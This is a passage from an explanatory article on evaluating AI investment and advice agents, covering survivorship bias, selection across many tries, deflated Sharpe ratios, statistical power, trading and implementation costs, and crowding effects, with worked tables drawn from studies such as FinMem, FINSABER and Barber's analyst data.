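The audit also can't measure skill in deciding how often to act. It keeps the number of changes fixed, so if an agent correctly worked out that it should buy more often, all of the benefit would count as C rather than S. For the household chatbot, C instead includes the losses from waiting too often.

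This matters for the agent that read social media. When the researchers gave it posts about the wrong company, the share of decisions it changed fell from 46% to 3%, but its returns did not measurably change. The posts strongly affected how often it traded, which the audit treats as given.

Finally, the audit needs to know what every possible action would have earned, which share prices usually show but a homeowner's records don't.

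### Reporting benefit and skill

A user can reasonably care about the total benefit and ignore where it came from. If advice moves someone's pension from cash into a diversified fund, the extra return pays for their retirement whether or not the adviser has any alpha. Jensen made a similar point about the funds he studied. He tested only whether their managers could predict prices, and the funds also helped investors by spreading their money across many companies.

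A model's builder has more reason to care about skill. Someone improving the household chatbot would want to know that it can partly distinguish harmless faults from serious ones, and that its main problem is that it recommends waiting too often. The total of −$350 shows neither, and a builder who saw only that figure might discard a model that needed a small correction.

A user should care about skill when deciding whether a past benefit will last. A gain from buying more often can become a loss in another year, as it did for the rule of buying before every earnings announcement. If most of the benefit comes from exposure, the user may be able to get it more cheaply. In Chen's data, buying in all 547 events where the rule had no position would have added about 51 basis points per event before costs, more than three times what the agent added. This shows how little the agent's choices contributed,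 although nobody could have been sure of the result beforehand.

An evaluator can serve both by reporting the total benefit against a named baseline, then the split. The figures for Chen's agent, in basis points per event, would look like this:

| | Result | What it's for |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit over the fixed rule, before costs | +15.2 (95% interval −45.2 to +69.2) | Whether the agent improved on the rule |
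| Total benefit after estimated trading costs | −1.2 (95% interval −59.8 to +54.3) | Whether a user should follow it |
| From the mix of changes | +25.8 | What a simpler strategy might provide |
| From choosing the events | −10.6 (better than 32% of random placements) | Whether the builder can claim skill |

The baseline in this table is only a fixed trading rule. A user who would otherwise have held an index fund needs another row comparing the agent with that fund.

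## Survivorship, repeated tries and luck

An adviser with no skill can appear to beat a fair baseline if the records leave out failures, if someone tried many versions and reported the best, or if the test was so short that luck decided the result.

### Missing failures

The best measurements of survivorship bias come from mutual funds. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) collected monthly returns for 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, mostly through mergers or liquidation, and they had done about 4% a year worse than the survivors. After allowing for market exposure and style, the survivors fell short of their expected return by 0.07% a month (an alpha of −0.07%), while all funds together fell short by 0.15%. A researcher who looked only at surviving funds would have missed about half of the shortfall.

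Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, report the 1996 study's estimate of survivorship bias as 0.9% a year. At 7% a year, $10,000 would grow to $38,700 in 20 years, but records inflated by 0.9% a year would show $45,800.

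Survivorship bias usually grows as the record gets longer. Carhart and his co-authors found a bias of only 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but about 1% in samples of more than 15 years. They show that the bias wouldn't depend on sample length if funds closed after a single bad year, but funds tend to close after several. A bad return last year has counted towards only one decision about closing the fund, whereas one from ten years ago has counted towards several, so older returns in a survivors-only sample have been screened more times.

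Missing failures can also make luck look like consistent skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that dropping failed funds can alone make past performance seem to predict future performance. Risky funds tend to do very well or very badly, and if the ones that do badly vanish, the rest will have good returns in both halves of the record. In real fund data, Carhart and his co-authors found that leaving out dead funds instead made performance look less consistent, probably because a fund with a bad first few years had to recover to stay in the sample. A survivors-only record can therefore make good results look either more or less likely to last than they are.

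### Users who quit and companies that vanish

People who follow an AI adviser's advice can also drop out. Suppose 100 people use an investing chatbot whose advice is equally likely to gain or lose 10% a year, so it is worth nothing on average. The 50 who lose money in the first year stop using it. Of the 50 who stay, half gain and half lose in the second year.

| How the evaluator averages the results | Result per year |
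|---|---|
| Only people who used the chatbot for both years | +5% |
| Each person's own average, then the average of all 100 | −2.5% |
| Everyone using it in a given year, then the average of the two years | 0% |

To get the right answer, an evaluator should list everyone at the start, keep each person's results until they leave, and average by date. Averaging by person can also include the people who quit, but it gives their single bad year as much weight as two years from someone who stayed.

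In medicine, survivorship bias could easily make the advice look worse than it is. Someone whose rash clears up has no reason to open the app again, so the remaining users may be the ones the advice didn't help.

Companies also drop out of tests of trading agents. *FinCon* (2024), which introduces a team of AI trading agents, chose its portfolios from 42 stocks that each had more than 800 news articles during the training and test periods combined. A company that stopped getting news coverage or stopped trading halfway through would probably not have qualified, and nobody could have applied this rule on the first day of the test.

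Forecasting tests have a similar problem when someone writes the questions in hindsight. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, point out that software that generates questions from heavily covered news will rarely produce any about companies that failed or quietly left the market. A forecaster who never predicts failure would then lose few points for it. Language models may already tend not to predict failure, since their training text covers large, surviving companies more fully. Kong and colleagues cite findings that models favour large companies when the evidence conflicts, a preference that would look like skill in a test made up of survivors.

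Developers also retire models. If they withdraw the weaker ones first, a ranking that lists only current models will show a better average record even if no adviser has improved. Someone who wants to know how people fared by following the leading chatbot of the day needs the results of every chatbot that once led.

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 and found that only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias.

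### The best of 100 advisers with no skill

Including every failure doesn't help if the evaluator then reports only the winner. Suppose 100 advisers have no skill, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The expected ratio of the best one after a year is about 2.5, for the following reasons:

1. **Luck in one record.** If yearly returns have volatility σ, an average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so its standard error is about 1/√T, which is 1 after one year.
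2. **The chance of a low score.** After a year, each adviser's measured ratio therefore follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the chance that it falls below x Φ(x).
3. **The chance that all the scores are low.** If the N advisers are independent, the chance that every one of them falls below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times, or Φ(x)ᴺ.
4. **The best score.** With 100 advisers, this chance is 50% when x is 2.46, so the best score is as likely to be above 2.46 as below it. The average best score is slightly higher, at 2.51, because the winner is occasionally very lucky.

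A convenient approximation for the average is:

expected best ≈ (1/√T) · [0.423 · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a probability back into a score. For 100 advisers and one year, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. The table lists the expected best ratio for other cases.

| Advisers with no skill | Half a year | One year | Four years |
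|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

*FinMem* (2023), which introduces a trading agent with a layered memory, notes that investors typically consider a Sharpe ratio above 2 excellent. The best of 100 unskilled advisers would exceed 2 in about 90% of one-year tests. That adviser would do even better in a rising market, because holding stocks then tends to give a positive ratio without any skill.

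### What counts as a try

The 100 advisers could be 100 versions of one chatbot. Anything a developer can change after seeing the results, such as the prompt, the model, the memory settings or the test period, adds to the number of tries.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, give the example of a researcher who tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times. Picking the combination with the best average over its five runs counts as 12 tries, while reporting the best single run counts as up to 60. If all the results were independent, the best result expected from luck alone after a year would be 1.6 with 12 tries and 2.3 with 60.

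Runs of the same prompt or similar prompts over the same days are not independent, however. If every pair of tries has correlation ρ, the expected best result is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 2.5 to 1.25 standard deviations, about the same as for six independent tries. Counting every small edit to a prompt as an independent try would therefore overcorrect for luck.

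Averaging runs with different random seeds makes a result more reliable, but picking the best run inflates it. In rta-bench-1, two runs of the same model ended about five percentage points apart.

FinMem's developers tried three attitudes to risk: cautious, adventurous, and one that switched between the two. For each stock, they reported the attitude that earned the most during the test. For Microsoft this was the adventurous one, which they attribute to the stock's general rise, something a user couldn't have known beforehand. They also repeated each test five times and checked statistical significance, but as Xu and colleagues point out, neither step corrects for choosing the best-earning attitude after seeing the results.

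Readers can introduce the same bias by looking only at the top of a ranking. LiveTradeBench compared 21 models over 50 trading days, or a fifth of a year. If the models had no skill and their results were independent, the best one's expected yearly Sharpe ratio over that period would be about 4.2. The ratio expected from luck would be lower in practice because the models could all buy the same 15 stocks, but the winner's ratio is still much weaker evidence of skill than the same ratio from a model chosen in advance.

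### Correcting for the number of tries

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, does with a formula much what Cowles did with playing cards:

DSR = Φ[ (S − S₀) · √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + ¼(g₄ − 1)S²) ]

S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, n is the number of periods, and S₀ is the ratio expected from the best try if none involved skill. The denominator allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The skewness g₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ rises with the frequency of extreme returns. A strategy that earns a little most months and occasionally loses a lot therefore gets less credit for the same Sharpe ratio.

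For ordinary daily returns, the denominator is close to 1, so the formula is roughly Φ[(S − S₀)√T] with yearly ratios. Suppose the winner has a ratio of 3 after one year. If it was the only try, S₀ is zero and the result is 99.9%. If it was the best of 100, S₀ is 2.5 and the result drops to 69%, well short of the usual 95% standard. With the same ratio after four years, the result would be back above 99.9%.

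The 69% measures how far the winner is above a typical lucky winner, allowing for noise. It isn't the chance that the adviser has skill. The best of 100 independent, unskilled advisers would reach a ratio of 3 in about 13% of one-year tests.

Calculating the deflated ratio requires a sensible estimate of the number of independent tries, which is hard to make for 100 similar prompts. White's reality check, from 2000, avoids this by using the returns of every try:

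1. For each try, subtract the baseline's return from the adviser's return on each day.
2. Subtract each try's own average from its daily figures, so that none of them has any advantage left.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random, using the same days for every try. This keeps similar prompts similar.
4. Record the average of the best try in that history.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the artificial winner does at least as well as the real one.

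If the artificial winners match the real winner in 20% of the histories, luck is a plausible explanation for the real winner's result. This test requires the developer to have kept the daily results of every prompt, including the failures. Xu and colleagues note that nobody can recover an unrecorded search afterwards.

A simpler protection is to choose the winner on one set of decisions and test it once on another. Metaculus does this when it picks its ten best bots. This leaves fewer decisions for the final test, and the protection is lost if the developer looks at the test result and then changes the prompt.

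*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms, all written by people, to at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Six months of returns are so noisy that even an unbiased backtest would have predicted them poorly. But the more backtests someone had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, as one would expect if people were picking lucky versions. The temptation to do this is greater now that a language model can write hundreds of versions overnight.

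### Too few outcomes

An evaluator who tests one adviser once, and keeps every failure, can still be unable to tell skill from luck. The usual measure is the t-statistic, which is the adviser's alpha divided by its standard error. If ω is the yearly volatility of the returns that market exposure and style don't explain, then after T years:

t = α / (ω/√T) = (α/ω) · √T

Researchers usually want t to be at least 2. Suppose an adviser has an alpha of 4% a year and an ω of 8%, a ratio of 0.5. That adviser would be very useful to an investor, but the expected value of t would take 16 years to reach 2. Even then, luck would leave the measured t below 2 about half the time.

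| Yearly alpha divided by its volatility | Years for an expected t of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

No current chatbot will still be in service in 16 years, but a test can be much shorter if the adviser makes many separate decisions, because t grows with the square root of the number of decisions. If the homeowner's four faults were typical, the differences in cost would average a loss of $350, with a standard deviation of about $840. It would then take about 23 faults for t to reach −2, and a popular app could collect that many in an hour.

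Decisions whose results depend on the same luck don't help nearly as much as independent ones. Suppose an adviser predicts whether stocks will beat the market the next day and is right 52% of the time. It needs about 2,500 independent predictions for the t-statistic to reach 2. The table shows how many trading days that takes, with and without a correlation of 0.1 between the results of predictions made on the same day.

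| Predictions per day | Days needed if independent | Days needed with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 250 | 475 |
| 100 | 25 | 273 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 252 |

Making ten predictions a day instead of one shortens the test by about eight years of trading, but going from 100 to 1,000 shortens it by only a month, because the test needs about 250 separate days however many stocks it covers.

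### FinMem's results on Microsoft

FinMem shows how much a short test can depend on its details. Its developers reported a gain of 23.26% from trading Microsoft shares over about six months. A later paper reports a loss of 22.04%, and critics often cite the two figures together. The table shows the source of each figure and two reruns of the original six months.

| Who ran the test | Test period | FinMem's return | Buying and holding |
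|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem's developers | October 2022 to April 2023 | +23.3% | +14.7% |
| FinCon's developers | October 2022 to June 2023 | −22.0% | +27.9% |
| FINSABER, with GPT-4o-mini | October 2022 to April 2023 | −7.1% | +21.2% |
| FINSABER, with GPT-4o | October 2022 to April 2023 | +12.8% | +21.2% |

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce the FINSABER backtest in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*. Nguyen and Pham attribute the 22% loss to a controlled re-evaluation by FINSABER, but Li and colleagues took that figure from FinCon. Li and colleagues present the reversal as the effect of adding two months to the test, although FinCon's developers had also trained FinMem on a different period, used a lower randomness setting, and reported the median of five runs.

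The extra two months can't explain the whole reversal. Going from a 23% gain to a 22% loss would take a fall of more than 36%, but FinMem's largest fall from a peak in the later test was 29.4%, so it must have been well behind the original result before those two months began.

Microsoft was not the only such case. FinMem beat buying and holding on all five stocks in its own developers' test, but on only two of those five in the test by FinCon's developers. FinCon's developers were promoting their own system, which came first on all eight stocks they tested. The FINSABER reruns are better evidence because they cover the original dates and Li and colleagues weren't promoting a rival agent. In those reruns, the choice of model alone changed FinMem's Microsoft result by 20 points.

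### Twenty years instead of six months

Li and colleagues then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, from 2004 to 2024. Each year they chose stocks from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later left the stock market. They used several selection rules, two of which appear below, and each rule covered between 63 and 91 companies. The agents traded each stock separately. ARIMA is a standard statistical forecasting method that uses only past prices.

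| | Random stocks: yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's was 6.6% a year when it traded recent winners, but this could easily be luck (p = 0.35). Both agents also did worse than buying and holding in years when the market rose strongly and in years when it crashed, so a different mix of good and bad years probably wouldn't have put them ahead.

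The long test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so we can infer little from it about agents built on the best models of late 2026. The models may also have memorized parts of the period. Li and colleagues argue that this could only have helped the agents, but Glasserman and Lin's distraction effect shows that knowledge of the future can also hurt trading results. Still, the test is good evidence against the claims that FinMem and FinAgent's developers based on six months of results for a few famous stocks. Li and colleagues estimate that their runs on the wider set of stocks cost about $700 in model fees, so expense is not a good reason to keep tests short.

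### How often researchers make these corrections

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examines 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions, the analysis and five predictions before the coding began. Language models coded the papers and had to support their answers with quotations, which a program checked against the papers.

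The median test lasted 12 months, and 18 papers tested on six months or less. Only 9% of the 75 papers adjusted a result for the number of tries. Another 31% (23 papers) reported a number of tries, more than Zhang had predicted, but 13 of those counted only repeated runs with different seeds. The other ten counted the versions they searched through, which is the number used to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio.

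Thirteen papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. If about 28 independent strategies with no skill were each tested for one year, the best would be expected to reach a ratio of 2.0 by luck. Zhang had predicted that papers with shorter tests would report higher ratios, but 13 papers were too few to check this.

Zhang builds and sells research tools in this area, so he benefits if readers conclude that existing tests are poor. He also chose the papers from his own collection. But his figures are easier to trust because he published the quotations and the analysis, and reported that three of his five predictions failed.

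Xu and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 18 studies selected to cover different kinds of system. In the backtests they examined, they found no procedure for handling companies that left the market and no correction for multiple tries. Eight of the ten papers with real market prices and complete dates had no continuous test as long as a year. The reviews cover some of the same papers, including FinMem and FinCon, so they aren't fully independent.

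Someone deciding whether to follow one of these agents has very little evidence that it works. In 51% of the trading tests that Zhang examined, the researchers hadn't even deducted trading costs. None of these reviews shows that the agents lack skill, however, because a strategy can be good even if its developers tested it badly.

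## What it costs to act on advice

About half of the tests in Zhang's review deducted nothing for trading costs, so they scored advice as though following it were free. In practice, people pay fees, act late and sometimes give up halfway. The resulting losses can easily exceed the gain from good advice, especially when an adviser keeps changing its recommendations.

### Paper portfolios and real ones

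Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave a name to the difference between the return on an imaginary portfolio and the return on the real one that copies it. As Leinweber (2002) explains in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, the paper portfolio buys everything the moment the investor decides to, halfway between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell. It pays no commission or tax. For a purchase:

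shortfall = Σ Sₜ(Pₜ − P₀) + (S − Σ Sₜ)(P_T − P₀) + fees

S is the number of shares wanted, P₀ is the price at the time of the decision, Sₜ is the number bought at price Pₜ, and P_T is the price when the test ends.

Suppose an adviser recommends buying 100 shares at $50. The follower buys 60 at $50.20, then gets distracted, and the price rises to $55. The 60 shares cost $12 more than they would have at the recommended price, and the 40 unbought shares would have gained $200. The shortfall is $212 before fees, nearly all of it from not buying the other 40 shares.

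The shortfall isn't a perfect measure of trading costs. The true cost depends on what the price would have been if the investor hadn't traded, and, as Leinweber points out, nobody can observe that. If good news lifts the price while an order is waiting, the shortfall includes that rise too.

### Value Line's newsletter and its fund

The best-known example is Value Line, a US firm that ranks about 1,700 stocks every week from 1 (best) to 5 and also runs a mutual fund. Leinweber reports that its recommendations returned 26.2% a year on paper from 1979 to 1991, while the fund returned 16.1%. Over 13 years, $100 would have grown to about $2,060 on paper and $700 in the fund.

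Leinweber attributes the gap to the cost of implementation, since by his account the fund made the recommended trades after only a slight delay. But trading costs alone probably can't explain ten percentage points a year. According to CBS News' *The Value Line Enigma*, the newsletter analyst Mark Hulbert estimated that someone who held only top-ranked stocks would have had a turnover of about 200% a year. That means replacing the whole portfolio twice, so each replacement would have had to cost 5% to explain the gap, which is plausible for very small companies but not for large ones.

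Other figures give a smaller gap. The Spokesman-Review's *Value Line Mutual Funds Trail Investment Survey* reports Hulbert's estimate that the newsletter had returned 18% a year since 1980, and a return of 12.8% for the fund over nearly the same period.

In later years, at least, the fund didn't follow the newsletter closely. *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund* (Opdyke and Kim, 2004) reports that the fund's managers had bought stocks ranked as low as 3. Over the five years to December 2003, the recommendations gained nearly 76% while the fund lost 19%. An outside fund run by First Trust followed the top-ranked list, updating its holdings every week. It gained 12.4% between June 2003 and September 2004, against 11.6% for the S&P 500 and 3.1% for Value Line's own fund.

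The Value Line gap therefore includes both the cost of following the advice and the results of ignoring it. An academic study also called *The Value Line Enigma* (2009) avoids the second problem by examining the rankings themselves from 1965 to 1996. It reports that they did better than standard models of stock returns would predict, but describes a profit after trading costs as doubtful.

### Stock analysts' recommendations

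Brokers' analysts rate stocks from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). In *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (2001), Barber, Lehavy and colleagues calculated what investors would have earned from 1986 to 1996 by buying the stocks with the best average ratings. They used more than 360,000 recommendations from 269 brokerage firms, and assumed that investors bought or sold a stock at the end of the day its average rating moved it into or out of the top group.

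Before costs, the top-rated stocks returned 4.13% a year more than their market exposure and style explained. But turnover was 458% a year, and Barber and colleagues estimated that buying and later selling a stock cost 1.31% of its value on average. Trading costs were therefore 6.0% a year.

Trading less often saved money but also lost much of the gain:

| How often the follower updates the portfolio | Gain before costs | Turnover | Trading costs | Gain after costs | Break-even cost of buying and selling |
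|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | +4.1% | 458% | 6.0% | −1.9% | 0.90% |
| Weekly | +2.2% | 395% | 5.2% | −3.0% | 0.55% |
| Twice a month | +2.5% | 346% | 4.5% | −2.0% | 0.73% |
| Monthly | +2.2% | 274% | 3.6% | −1.4% | 0.79% |

The last column is the gain before costs divided by turnover. If buying and selling cost less than 0.90%, someone who updated daily would still have gained on average. Barber and colleagues calculate that the cost would have had to be below about 0.30% for that gain to be statistically significant.

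These figures apply to someone who trades only because of the ratings. An investor who was going to buy a stock anyway pays roughly the same costs whichever one they choose, so most of the costs cancel when the evaluator subtracts the baseline. Barber and colleagues make this point and conclude that the ratings were still useful to such an investor.

Trading is much cheaper now, at least for some investors. Swedroe's *Trading Cost Truths* reports that one large institution's trades moved the price against it by just under 9 basis points on average. If buying and selling cost 18 basis points combined, a turnover of 458% would cost only 0.8% a year. Analysts' top picks would be well worth following if they still earned an extra 4.13%, but the data end in 1996 and can't show whether they do.

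A strategy may be expensive to follow even if its individual trades cost little. Patton and Weller (2018) estimated the cost of following investment styles by comparing what mutual funds earned from each style with what the style earned on paper. Their estimate includes anything that made the funds earn less than the style did on paper, whereas the institution's 9 basis points cover only the trades it chose to make.

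### A formula for net value

For an investor, the yearly value of following an adviser after costs is:

net value = (g − d − x − cT) · W − F − M − hw

- **W** is the amount invested, and **g** is the yearly gain over the baseline before costs, as a share of W.
- **d** is the share of W lost by acting late, and **x** is the share lost to extra tax, since selling a profitable investment can bring a tax bill forward or raise the rate.
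- **T** is turnover, and **c** is the cost of buying and then selling, as a share of the amount traded. It includes commission, the spread between dealers' buying and selling prices, and the price impact of each trade.
- **F** is the fee for the advice, and **M** is the cost of running the model if the fee doesn't already cover it.
- **h** is the number of hours the follower spends on it, and **w** is what an hour is worth to them.

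All of these should be extra costs compared with the baseline. Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even trading cost:

c = [(g − d − x) · W − F − M − hw] / (T · W)

Suppose a chatbot's advice would earn an investor an extra 3% a year before costs, with a turnover of 200%. The subscription costs $20 a month, and following the advice takes an hour a month, which the investor values at $25.

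| | $50,000 invested | $20,000 invested |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before costs (3%) | $1,500 | $600 |
| Lost by acting late (0.4%) | −$200 | −$80 |
| Extra tax (0.5%) | −$250 | −$100 |
| Subscription | −$240 | −$240 |
| Time | −$300 | −$300 |
| **Left to pay for trading** | **$510** | **−$120** |
| Amount bought and sold in a year | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| **Break-even trading cost** | **0.51%** | None |

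The first investor profits from following the advice as long as buying and selling costs less than 0.51%. The second investor would lose money even if trading were free, because the subscription and the time cost as much for a small portfolio as for a large one. With these figures, anyone with less than about $26,000 would lose money by following the advice.

An evaluator who reports results before and after costs can also see whether costs are the main problem. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained 100 versions of an AI trading model that learned by trial and error. The median version traded 18.7% of its portfolio every day, which cost it 29.4 percentage points of return over the test. Only 29 versions beat buying and holding after costs. Adding the costs back raised this to 39, so most versions would have been poor advisers even if trading were free. A simple rule that bought recent winners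 traded slightly more, paid the same charges and did better than 82 of the 100.

### Effort, side effects and changing one's mind

The same calculation works for other advice, although the costs are harder to put in dollars. The original comparison for the homeowner with four faults counted the $200 charge for each repair but not the time spent waiting for the repairer. Suppose each visit also costs $100 in time off work. Always calling means four visits and following the chatbot means one, so the chatbot's disadvantage shrinks from $350 to $275 per fault. It would disappear if each visit cost about $467 in time off work.

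Including the cost of acting can make an adviser look better if it recommends doing less than people normally do. Stock-picking tests can give the impression that these costs always count against the adviser, because the baseline is usually to buy an index fund and hold it.

The calculation should also include side effects. If an evaluator scores advice to take a sleeping pill only by hours slept, the score won't reflect that someone who follows it may be too drowsy to drive the next morning.

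Some advice is also expensive to undo. If a chatbot recommends buying a house in a cheaper city and the follower hates it there, they have to sell. *Many a slip between the cup and the lip!*, a set of slides on trading costs, puts an estate agent's commission at 5% to 6% of a home's value, or $20,000 to $24,000 on a $400,000 house. If a quarter of followers sell, the average cost of following the advice rises by $5,000 to $6,000. An evaluator who measured the outcome six months after the move would miss most of this cost. Advice to rent there for a year first might look worse at six months but would cost much less to reverse.

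### Following half of a plan

People who follow half of an adviser's recommendations don't necessarily get half of the value. Suppose an adviser recommends buying a share at $100 and later selling it at $120, after which the price falls to $90. Someone who follows both recommendations gains $20, but someone who buys and misses the recommendation to sell is left with a $10 loss.

Let p be the chance that a person who bought also sells on time. The average result for buyers is:

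20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10

Buyers lose money on average if fewer than a third of them sell on time. If half do, the average gain is $5. An evaluator who assumed that the gain is proportional to the share of buyers who sell on time would have expected $10.

Delay can also reduce returns. In Barber's data, followers who reacted to every change in the ratings a week late earned about 2% a year before costs instead of 4.13%. They would still have made about as many trades, so their costs would hardly have fallen.

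With other plans, the first step provides most of the value. A chatbot might advise someone whose savings are all in one company's shares to move them into an index fund, then rebalance every year and switch to a slightly cheaper provider. Moving into the index fund removes most of the risk, even if the person does nothing else.

An evaluator can find out which kind of plan an adviser gives by replaying its advice with some steps missing or late. The missing steps should be the ones real users skip, because people may be much more willing to act on a recommendation to buy than on one to sell at a loss.

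### Whether to blame the adviser

People disagree about whether an adviser's score should drop when users don't follow through. Those who think it should argue that getting someone to act is part of giving advice. A doctor doesn't help patients by prescribing a diet none of them can stick to, and the same applies to a chatbot whose investment plan requires users to check prices every afternoon.

An adviser can't control what people do, which is an argument against scoring it by what users carry out. Value Line's fund managers thought they could improve on its rankings, but that didn't make the rankings any worse. Such scoring could also reward an adviser for pressuring users. In the UK trial of personal advice, about three-quarters of participants said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, with no lasting benefit to their well-being, so more persuasive advice isn't necessarily more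 valuable.

When users don't follow through, the reason seems a better guide than a general rule to whether the loss should count against the adviser. It should count if they forget a step, misunderstand it or find it too much work, because a better adviser could have planned for that, but not if they understood the advice and deliberately did something else. Evaluators often won't know the reason, but they can report two results, one for people who follow the whole plan, with the effort and expense that takes, and one for users as they actually behave. A large difference would be a reason for a developer to make the plan easier to follow before trying to make it cleverer.

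### When many people get the same advice

Some advice gets worse as more people follow it. If a navigation app sends every driver down the same quiet street, the street becomes congested. Other advice can come true because people act on it. If a popular chatbot warns that a bank may fail, so many customers might withdraw their money that the bank does fail.

When an adviser recommends a stock, followers who buy first gain as later followers push up the price, so the recommendation seems to have been right. The later followers pay the higher price and may lose money when it falls back. A live record that starts from the price before the recommendation would credit the adviser with a gain that most followers never received.

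Wang's replay charged for price impact in proportion to the square root of an order's size. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes this pattern as one of the most robust regularities that researchers have found in markets in the last 30 years. The general formula multiplies Wang's charge by a constant, Y, which is usually around 1:

impact = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the total amount traded that day. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated Y at 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. He had to infer which trades belonged to the same large order, because the exchange's data are anonymous.

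This can affect small investors too. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) examined 7.7 million large orders by US institutions and found that prices respond to total purchases minus total sales, regardless of whether one investor or many placed the orders. This holds only on average, as the paper's formula explained less than 1% of the variation in daily price movements.

Suppose a chatbot finds a stock that will rise by 20 basis points more than the market, and each follower invests $10,000. The stock has a daily volatility of 2%, people trade $1 billion of it a day, and Y is 0.69. For simplicity, assume that each follower pays the full rise in price caused by the followers' combined buying and that selling costs nothing.

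| Followers | Gain in a replay that ignores price impact | Cost of price impact | Actual gain per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $4.36 | $15.64 |
| 1,000 | $20 | $13.80 | $6.20 |
| 2,000 | $20 | $19.52 | $0.48 |
| 10,000 | $20 | $43.64 | −$23.64 |

The advice stops being profitable at about 2,100 followers. The followers' combined profit is largest at about 930, so a developer that wanted to help its users as much as possible would stop recommending the stock at that point.

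### Investors during ChatGPT outages

This calculation assumes that followers act together, and there is some evidence that ChatGPT's users do. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 occasions in 2023 and 2024 when ChatGPT went down while the US stock market was open. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. She compared each five-minute period of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for the same stock. The final data covered 2,340 stocks.

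She identified individual investors' trades by their prices, because brokers often fill such orders at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price. During ChatGPT outages, the number of these trades fell by 6.3%, which suggests that some investors were using it to decide what to trade.

Stocks also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. Within an industry, the strongest shared movement explained 14.1% of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 20.8% at other times. Volatility fell by about 9%, and trades moved prices 15% less. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' opinions more alike, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

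Some of the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. If ChatGPT led people to make the same trades, orders should have been more evenly split between buying and selling during outages, but she found no significant change. The evidence that ChatGPT made investors overreact when selling was mostly borderline significant. The data contain about 1.6 million observations but only 21 outages. She reports that market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% during the outages, which seems a lot for a 6.3% drop in individual investors' trades, so those days may have been unusually calm for other reasons.

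Xiaoxue He cites a contrary finding by Even-Tov and colleagues, that investors' holdings became more correlated when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. Her own data don't show who used ChatGPT, what it told them or how much they earned. Her study is therefore better evidence that popular chatbots can affect prices than that following their advice loses money.

Developers could reduce crowding by recommending different but equally suitable investments to different people. Advice to buy a broad index fund causes much less crowding because it spreads followers' money across hundreds of large companies. For narrower recommendations, an evaluator who reports a backtest should also estimate how many people could follow the advice before the gain disappears. A developer with millions of users should know that number before giving the advice.

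## How to score a choice that nobody made

Share prices show what a small investor would have earned from any stock, including the ones they never bought. A clinic's records, by contrast, may show that a patient who took antibiotics recovered in five days, but not how long the same patient would have been ill without them. If an AI adviser would have recommended no antibiotics for that patient, the records contain no outcome with which to score that advice.

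Evaluators can estimate the missing outcome from similar people who received a different treatment, or they can build a simulation that generates it.

### Judges and bail

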